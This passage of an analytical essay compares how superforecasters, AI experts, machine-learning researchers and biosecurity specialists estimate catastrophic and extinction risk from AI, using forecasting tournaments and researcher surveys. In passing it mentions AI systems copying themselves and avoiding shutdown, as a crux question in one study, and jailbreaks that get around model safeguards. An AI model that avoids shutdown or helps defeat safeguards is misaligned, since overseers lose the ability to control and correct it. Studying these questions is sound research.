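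The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if the population fell below 5,000. The medians below for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from another of the institute's posts, by Hadshar. The first two rows count only the AI experts.

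| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |

### How the gap would change a benchmark

Replacing the AI experts with superforecasters would cut the estimated odds of extinction from AI about eightfold. But AI's share of a benchmark would change much less if experts on other dangers also gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters, as the nuclear experts did. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear weapons was 0.55%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.074%, a factor of about 7.5 in odds. AI is therefore roughly five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by either the field experts' estimates or the superforecasters'.

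The close match could be luck, since there were only 12 nuclear experts. If it isn't, experts in each field may exaggerate its danger by a similar factor, or superforecasters may give low answers to any question about extinction.

The severity of the harm makes a much bigger difference to the shares than the choice between these panels does. Here are the superforecasters' medians for three dangers by 2100, with benchmark shares that compare only these three (rounding makes one column add up to 101%):

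| Danger | Catastrophe | Share | Extinction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 31% | 0.38% | 82% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 58% | 0.074% | 16% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 12% | 0.01% | 2% |

A funder who wants to prevent catastrophes would conclude that AI should get less than a third of the money, while a funder who cares only about extinction would give it more than four-fifths. (The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament. The institute's funders had worried that a long public discussion of the subject would spread dangerous information.)

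The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money on catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share in every case except the final survey's $50 billion question, where superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI. Superforecasters therefore wanted the next dollar to go to AI even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. A comparison of probabilities with current spending shares would miss this if it ignored what additional money could achieve.

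The tournament helps little in deciding how to divide effort within AI safety research, because it treated AI as a single cause. A superforecaster who answered 0.38% could have been thinking mainly of misaligned AI or mainly of people misusing AI. Deciding how to balance research on loss of control against research on AI-enabled pandemics would require separate questions about each risk.

### How independent the two groups were

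About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk. Two hundred hours is about five weeks of full-time work, so most of the experts were not specialists in existential risk, at least that year.

These figures cover experts of all kinds. The organisers said the sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology and existential-risk researchers at think tanks, but didn't separate AI safety researchers from other AI researchers. The AI experts' forecasts therefore can't be treated as the view of either the safety field or the machine-learning profession. Superforecaster Peter McCluskey, whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction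 Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

The large difference in meetup attendance makes a selection effect plausible, and the effect could be big. Suppose that 12 of the 29 AI experts who answered the extinction question had attended a meetup, which would match the overall rate. If those 12 gave the highest answers, the median of the other 17 would be the ninth-lowest of the 29 answers, which could be far below 3%. If attendance was unrelated to people's answers, removing the 12 would probably change the median little. Publishing separate medians for attendees and non-attendees would show which case is closer to the truth.

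Even a large difference could come from learning, since people who attend meetups have probably also read more about AI risk. Attending one meetup is also weak evidence that someone belongs to the community. The 9% figure is more useful because it means about eight of the 88 superforecasters had attended, and removing even the eight most worried would lower the group's median only slightly. Contact with effective altruism is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of any error in the superforecasters' estimates.

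### Why the debate changed few minds

Members of each group also disagreed a lot with one another. The five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI, so at least three of the 29 AI experts were less worried than the typical superforecaster. The 16 superforecasters with the best scores had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

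Among both superforecasters and experts, those who were better at predicting other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. If that skill correlates with long-range accuracy, the low estimates deserve more weight. But superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know one another's opinions.

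Despite four months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments, neither side moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most convinced of the danger from AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, as we'd expect if they mostly talked to people who shared their worries. But many people assume that others think as they do, so the mistake isn't good evidence of a closed community.

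Participants had more mundane explanations. McCluskey thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on the main disagreements. Others recalled being tired by the time the two groups met, and some doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed well in comment threads. Dropout was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Since the AI medians include 29 or 30 of the 32 AI experts, dropout probably harmed the discussion more than it distorted those medians.

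### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a narrower subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and asked them for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world's economy or population tiny for at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy (the project's funder, now called Coefficient Giving) and by others in effective altruism.

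The median concerned participant began at 25% and finished at 20%, while the median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The odds implied by the final figures differ by a factor of about 200, compared with a factor of 8 for extinction in the tournament. Rosenberg and colleagues deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly, so this isn't an estimate of how far superforecasters usually differ from safety researchers. Some of the movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

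Fatigue and misunderstanding are less convincing explanations here than in the tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. This is also evidence against the idea that anyone who learns the arguments will come to share the safety field's estimates. It's not very strong evidence, because people easily persuaded by the arguments were unlikely to be available as committed sceptics.

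Participants spent much of their time looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

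That average could give too gloomy an impression of what evidence can do. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with two imaginary people, one who puts the risk at 25% and one who puts it at 1%. Suppose both are considering the same question and each thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. Their estimates would then change as follows:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
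|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the answer is yes | 6.2% | 3.4% | 2.8 points |
| If the answer is no | 29.7% | 0.4% | 29.3 points |

A yes would almost end the disagreement, but the expected gap is still 24 points (0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3). Whenever two people agree on how likely each answer is, learning the answer cannot bring them closer on average, because the average of each person's possible new estimates equals their current one. So one particular answer can have a large effect even when the expected effect is small.

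The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and seeing AI systems seek power in harmful ways. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would suggest new information. But it also means people within each group expect to change their minds together, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

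Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both sides thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as very low human well-being, the median risk estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

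That question changed both the deadline and the kinds of harm that counted, so it can't show which change brought the groups together. The tournament's final survey changed only the deadline. Participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. AI experts then put the chance of extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%. The extra century reduces the ratio of the experts' odds to the superforecasters' odds from 6.3 to 2.4. A superforecaster benchmark whose questions stop in 2100 may therefore understate the long-term danger that superforecasters themselves see.

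Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement often comes from assumptions about the world that go well beyond AI. The sceptics considered the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. They were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

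If this is right, replacing safety researchers with superforecasters replaces one set of assumptions in the benchmark with another. That is still useful, because a conclusion that holds under both sets is better supported. The two sides may also disagree less about what to do than about the size of the risk. Several sceptics considered even a 1% risk high, and one thought policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

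### Superforecasters and a broader set of experts

The experts in both projects came largely from circles that already worried about existential risk. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly about the future of AI, has a different mix of experts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters. Some of the think-tank researchers may well work on AI safety, but economists and computer scientists don't usually choose their profession because of a view about extinction.

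The panel's breadth is a drawback for studying particular risks. In a discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, one of the organisers explained that the institute usually studies risks in separate projects so that it can recruit people who know the particular danger well. The panel's experts also disagree a lot. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that differences between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

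In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, so superforecasters don't generally dismiss harm from AI. But a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would kill about 16 million times as many people as an event that killed 50, and a group can easily expect the smaller event while thinking the larger one unlikely.

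The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights give the experts' medians for the larger event but not the superforecasters', so the best available comparison is with the 2022 tournament, which used the same 10% threshold. The 2026 medians come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Panel | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
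| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 2% | 5% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | 2.13% |

In log-odds, LEAP's experts are almost exactly halfway between the tournament's two groups at both dates. If superforecasters hadn't changed their minds since 2022, using a broader set of experts would have roughly halved the tournament's gap. But they may well have, given how much AI improved in those four years, and the remaining gap could then be larger or smaller. The tournament's experts had also spent months debating the question, so recruitment wasn't the only difference between the projects. The comparison suggests that the choice of experts matters a lot, but it can't establish how much of the gap is due to selection.

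LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. That is close to the tournament superforecasters' 9% and half the tournament experts' 20%.

Forecasters in general still disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe. A commission in the medical journal *The Lancet* consulted several and found "wide divergence" in their estimates, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

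LEAP's conditional questions suggest one possible source of the disagreement. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Those odds differ by a factor of 5.4, nearly as large as the gap between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters. Two people who agree about how dangerous any given AI system would be could therefore give very different risk estimates because one expects faster progress.

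The median expert also attributed more of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI when progress was faster, about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. Some experts who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. A pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help could count as an AI catastrophe or a biological one, depending partly on definitions, and a benchmark that doesn't specify which may count the same deaths twice.

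The panel distinguished between kinds of AI harm only for the smaller event. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer expected people to deliberately turn AI into a weapon. This breakdown is closer to what a research funder needs than a single figure for AI, but the most likely causes of 50 deaths may differ from those of 800 million.

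### How much weight superforecasters deserve

Superforecasters have less to gain than safety researchers from a high risk estimate, and most have no connection to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety research, paid for the 2023 project, but a forecaster paid for taking part earns the same fee whether their estimate is high or low.

Superforecasters' accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. Accuracy on short-range questions therefore gives little reason to prefer the lower risk estimates to the higher ones.

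Other forecasters with good records also give different answers. Users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from volunteers, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9% around the time of the tournament, five times the superforecasters' figure. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters' accuracy on the institute's benchmark. Two months later the institute asked four leading models about an AI catastrophe, and their median forecast was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, almost the same as that of the tournament's AI experts. The models' forecasts came four years after the superforecasters', and their training data presumably include many of the safety field's arguments, so they aren't a neutral check. But if accuracy on short-term questions were enough to settle long-term ones, these groups' forecasts should be much closer together.

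*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology, argues more broadly that no validated method exists for producing these estimates, whoever supplies them. It also argues that governments should not impose costly policies based on estimates they can't explain to the public. Narayanan nevertheless advises LEAP and thinks forecasting works well for many other questions about AI.

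Their objection is a good reason to ask forecasters for their reasoning as well as a number. A funder still has to compare risks, because dividing a budget means judging which dangers deserve more work, even if nobody writes down a probability.

Superforecasters' lack of technical knowledge is a more specific weakness, and it matters more for some parts of the question than for others. The tournament's teams disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would be misaligned, and machine-learning researchers ought to know more about both. They also disagreed about whether AI could reach people in remote places, whether governments would regulate it effectively and whether companies would give it control of critical systems. Superforecasters have spent years predicting what governments will do, so they may be at least as good as AI experts on some of those points. A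 survey that asked about each step separately could use their answers on politics and institutions without depending on their guesses about how AI systems will behave.

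## Using machine-learning researchers outside safety

Machine-learning researchers should know more than superforecasters about how fast AI is likely to improve and how well its developers can control it. They are also easy to recruit without going through the safety community. An analyst can email every author at a large conference, whereas the Summit's organisers had to choose whom to invite.

Machine-learning researchers outside safety aren't neutral. Their careers depend on the technology, and people who came to think it very dangerous may have left the profession or never entered it. Many have hardly studied the arguments about catastrophic risk, and most don't answer surveys.

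### The AI Impacts survey of 2,778 authors

The usual reference point for this panel is a survey that AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal two years later. They listed about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found working email addresses for 18,459. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied. Some respondents work on AI safety, since safety researchers publish at the same conferences.

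Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Everyone also received a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues gives the results in the most detail.

| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
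|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming high-level machine intelligence will exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

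Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should not be higher than that of extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances overall. Much of this difference comes from rounding. People tend to answer 5% or 10%, and the median jumps to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. Here, that took a rise of only four percentage points in the share giving such answers. The means are closer together, but the mean for loss of control is still higher.

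Comparing medians could easily mislead an analyst, because doubling the estimated odds of one risk is enough to reverse its ranking against another of similar size. Anyone building a benchmark should therefore ask about every risk in the same form and report more than the median.

The 100-year limit made little difference, so the lack of a deadline in the main question probably explains little of the gap between these authors and the Summit respondents.

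Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive, so technical knowledge evidently doesn't protect people from framing effects. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date for outperforming them in every occupation was 2116, even though the two events are nearly the same. Asking people for the year in which a given probability would be reached, instead of the probability by a given year, cut the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence from 34 years to 17.

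The median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which is also a little suspicious because the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between the last two surveys. LEAP's experts thought faster progress would make a catastrophe more likely, but the survey respondents' mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. One explanation is that respondents had to assume such machines would exist at some point, so the date may not have mattered. Another is that they used "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

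Grace and colleagues mention two results that make the second explanation more plausible. A 2019 survey of 524 authors from two of the same conferences used almost identical outcomes and found a median of 2% for the extremely bad one. In a separate study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to working with numbers.

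### The 85% who did not answer

About 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If we assume nothing about the people who didn't reply, the share of all contacted authors who would say the same could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. Narrowing that range requires evidence about why people didn't reply.

Grace and colleagues tried to stop opinions about risk from affecting who replied. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They also offered everyone $50, which gave people a reason to take part that had little to do with their views. In an earlier pilot, payment had raised the response rate substantially. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest when they reached the questions about extinction.

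The team then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Correcting for the shortage of industry researchers would change little, because their median was 5%, the same as in academia. Researchers in Asia replied somewhat less often than average, and respondents who took their first degree there had a median of 10%, so a more representative group of respondents might have been slightly more worried.

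These checks can't detect people who declined because of their opinions. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, argues that there were too few of them to matter. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, which Grace considers too high. At 10%, they would be 8.5% of everyone contacted. Even if all of them would have answered below 5%, the median for the whole group would still be 5%, assuming the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. It would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers received, which is also 5% because so many people gave exactly that answer.

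Safety researchers keen to respond could have distorted the result in the other direction. Grace uses the 10.3% of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a rough upper limit on how many there were. Even if everyone in that group gave a high estimate, removing them would again move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original responses. The median would fall to the 41st percentile only if both distortions were this large. At that percentile, the answer to the question about extremely bad outcomes is just below 5%.

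It is harder to rule out a mild tendency across the whole profession for researchers who see more risk to be more likely to reply. In the selection model described earlier, with σ = 2.4, a true median of 2% would appear as 5% if researchers who put the risk at 10% were only about 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who put it at 1%.

The best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little about AI risk, having at most discussed it a few times. Their median answer on the extinction questions was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have replied out of concern about the subject. Some equally uninformed people may still have ignored the invitation because they find speculation about the future of AI silly, so selection bias remains possible.

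Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%. The difference from 5% is 0.63 in log-odds, about a third of the gap between the machine-learning authors and the Summit respondents. As in Field's 2025 survey, the difference could come from learning or from worried people choosing to read more. Both groups had a median of 5% on the question about extremely bad outcomes.

### Objections to the questions

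Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist. He would rather fund careful analysis of each risk than ask how much to worry. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions left out how AI would cause extinction.

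Dietterich is right that not every researcher accepts the assumption, but the assumption can't explain the 5% median. The three extinction questions didn't include it, and their medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. Van Erven's objection is harder to answer. A respondent thinking of engineered pandemics and one thinking of rogue AI systems could both have said 5%, and a funder couldn't learn from those answers which risk to work on.

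Grace replied to the magazine that there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. Grace later added that half the respondents had answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction in the survey.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told the magazine that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she did. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to reply as the average author. But 59% of the highly cited authors who replied gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, almost the same share as among all respondents. The share was 48% among people with at least 20 years in their field, so a panel of veterans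 might be a little less worried.

Critics also pointed out that the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on AI safety. Grace says that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that the team had little reason to please anyone because funding for such surveys has been easy to find. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that AI Impacts adjusted the results, but funders can also influence which questions get asked. Most respondents came from outside the safety field, but the decision to ask them for a probability of extinction, and not of other harms, reflects the field's interests.

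In their survey, Grace and colleagues collected ratings of concern about separate dangers, not comparable probabilities. They asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations each got 73%. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong ranked seventh by extreme concern, below biased decisions.

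At most, these percentages suggest a ranking of the scenarios. They can't serve as benchmark shares, because a respondent could express extreme concern about all 11. The ratings also don't show whether a respondent was concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible.

The survey is more useful to funders where it separates the importance of a problem from the value of working on it. It presented computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today. A funder could therefore use the same survey to justify ranking a risk as highly important while assigning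 it only an average share of additional researchers.

Seventy percent of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. The definition of safety research was broad and included policy research on spreading AI's benefits, so the result doesn't show that respondents support the current mix of projects.

### The greatest worry and the size of a risk

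*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, from University College London, that seems at first to contradict the 5% median. Only 3% of answers named existential risk as the respondent's greatest worry about AI.

The team collected the names of people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv since 2020, and invited 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 without offering payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. The larger sample doesn't make this survey more representative than the AI Impacts one.

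It asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. The researchers sorted 3,718 answers into categories, with up to three for each answer:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

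Open-ended questions let people raise concerns that a fixed questionnaire might leave out, but an analyst still has to sort the answers into categories. Worries about advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk and alignment. The five categories total at most 12%, and less if some answers fell into more than one. These worries can look rare or about as common as malicious use, depending on how an analyst groups them.

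A person's greatest worry also depends on more than probability. As a simple model, suppose someone's worry about a danger is its probability multiplied by the weight they give the outcome. A researcher who gives extinction a probability of 5% and a weight of 10 has a worry of 0.5. If the same researcher gives damaging misinformation a probability of 90% and a weight of 1, that worry is 0.9, so they would name misinformation as their greatest worry. If every researcher gave these numbers, nobody would name extinction, but the median estimate of its probability would still be 5%.

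Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were most concerned about false information, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%.

The two results are still slightly hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people means 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who believed the 5% and ranked dangers by expected deaths would have to name extinction. Most researchers apparently don't rank their worries that way, or don't take the number so literally. The London survey also didn't ask for probabilities, so many of its respondents might have given much lower ones.

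Asking researchers for a single worry loses information about how worrying they find the other risks. If 100 researchers all thought malicious use slightly more worrying than loss of control, malicious use would get 100% of the answers and loss of control none. An analyst who treated those figures as benchmark shares would conclude that all work on loss of control was wasted, even though the panel considered the two almost equally worrying.

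O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for asking experts for probabilities, which they say hides the experts' uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns. They call their 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks, and urge policymakers to deal with harms that already concern the public. Their survey shows that existential risk is not what most researchers worry about first. But it can't show that the risk is small or over-researched, since the answers depend on w as well as p.

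The survey also bears on whether working in AI makes people optimistic about it. Of the researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. Researchers employed by companies were also more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. But in the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher in both industry and academia put the chance of extinction at 5%. If careers in AI lower people's risk estimates, working for a company doesn't seem to lower them further.

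Respondents who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry. About 5% of them did, compared with 1% of other respondents.

Both surveys are now old, given how much AI has improved since. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. A quick poll of about 100 researchers couldn't replace the older surveys, because even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. If 3% of the profession held a view, such a poll would find about three people who held it, on average.

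### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can't establish how common a view is either, but they can show why researchers disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff at the leading AI companies and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

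This doesn't show that 80% of machine-learning researchers agree. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects like "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems could repeatedly design better AI systems without needing people. Another eight came from conference workshops, several of which were on closely related subjects. The other ten came through recommendations and personal contacts, including contacts from the MATS training programme for safety researchers. Of the 182 people invited, 157 didn't take part.

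The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Participants gave several explanations for this difference. Company staff said they had seen earlier predictions of AI's limits fail, and that their employers encouraged them to discuss the subject. One academic said that raising it at a university could make someone look like a crackpot. Some thought that strong believers leave universities for the companies, while sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress.

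These explanations correspond to learning, community influence, selection and incentives, which could also account for safety researchers' high estimates. The interviews can't show how much each contributes. But participants reported that colleagues at similar institutions tend to think alike, so errors within each group are probably correlated.

A panel "outside safety" could therefore give quite different answers depending on where its members work. In the London survey, 77% of respondents came from universities and research organisations. The AI Impacts survey found similar risk estimates in industry and academia, but most of industry is not a leading AI laboratory, so an analyst should report the laboratories separately. Not all academics are as sceptical as some of those interviewed. In the 2023 survey, about 300 authors judged the argument that AI-driven research could speed up technological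 progress more than tenfold within five years, and their median answer was "about even chance".

Automated research is also hard to fit into a benchmark. In 18 of the interviews, participants said it would make other AI risks worse, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous capabilities. Listing it beside bioweapons and loss of control would count some of the same harm twice. A better questionnaire would ask for two probabilities for each catastrophe, one assuming that AI soon automates most AI research and one assuming that it doesn't. Company and academic researchers could then disagree about how likely automation is without this affecting their estimates of what would follow.

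## Using biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists

Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists are well placed to answer questions that assume a given level of AI progress. They should know from practical experience which steps in an attack are hardest, how often past attempts succeeded and which attacks existing defences would stop. They have no special insight into how fast AI will improve or whether an AI system might escape human control. A virologist's training also helps little in deciding whether pandemics deserve more research than cyberattacks.

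### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The largest published test of such a panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of whether language models could help people make biological weapons. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises answers from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

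Fifty-nine percent of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute found them in leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering-biology consortium, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Someone who attends such a workshop probably already thinks AI matters for biological risk, so some selection bias remains. But few molecular biologists can have chosen their career because they were worried about AI.

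The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected AI to reach this level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

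That mistake affects the 0.3% too, because an overall estimate should average over futures with and without the capability. Someone who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability can't consistently put the chance of the capability above 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This limit need not hold exactly for group medians. The headline figure, which an analyst would naturally copy into a benchmark, therefore included a forecast of AI progress by people chosen for their knowledge of other subjects.

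The study is more useful on tractability. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise an influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their leading models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules), and major economies made sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

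A funder persuaded by that estimate might pay for work on DNA-screening laws, which wouldn't appear in a count of AI safety papers. But the experts did not estimate how much work it would take to get the measures adopted, and the first measure fails if anyone releases an equally capable model that users can download and modify.

### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments can check some of these beliefs directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Participants had a stocked laboratory and safety training but no instructions for the experiments.

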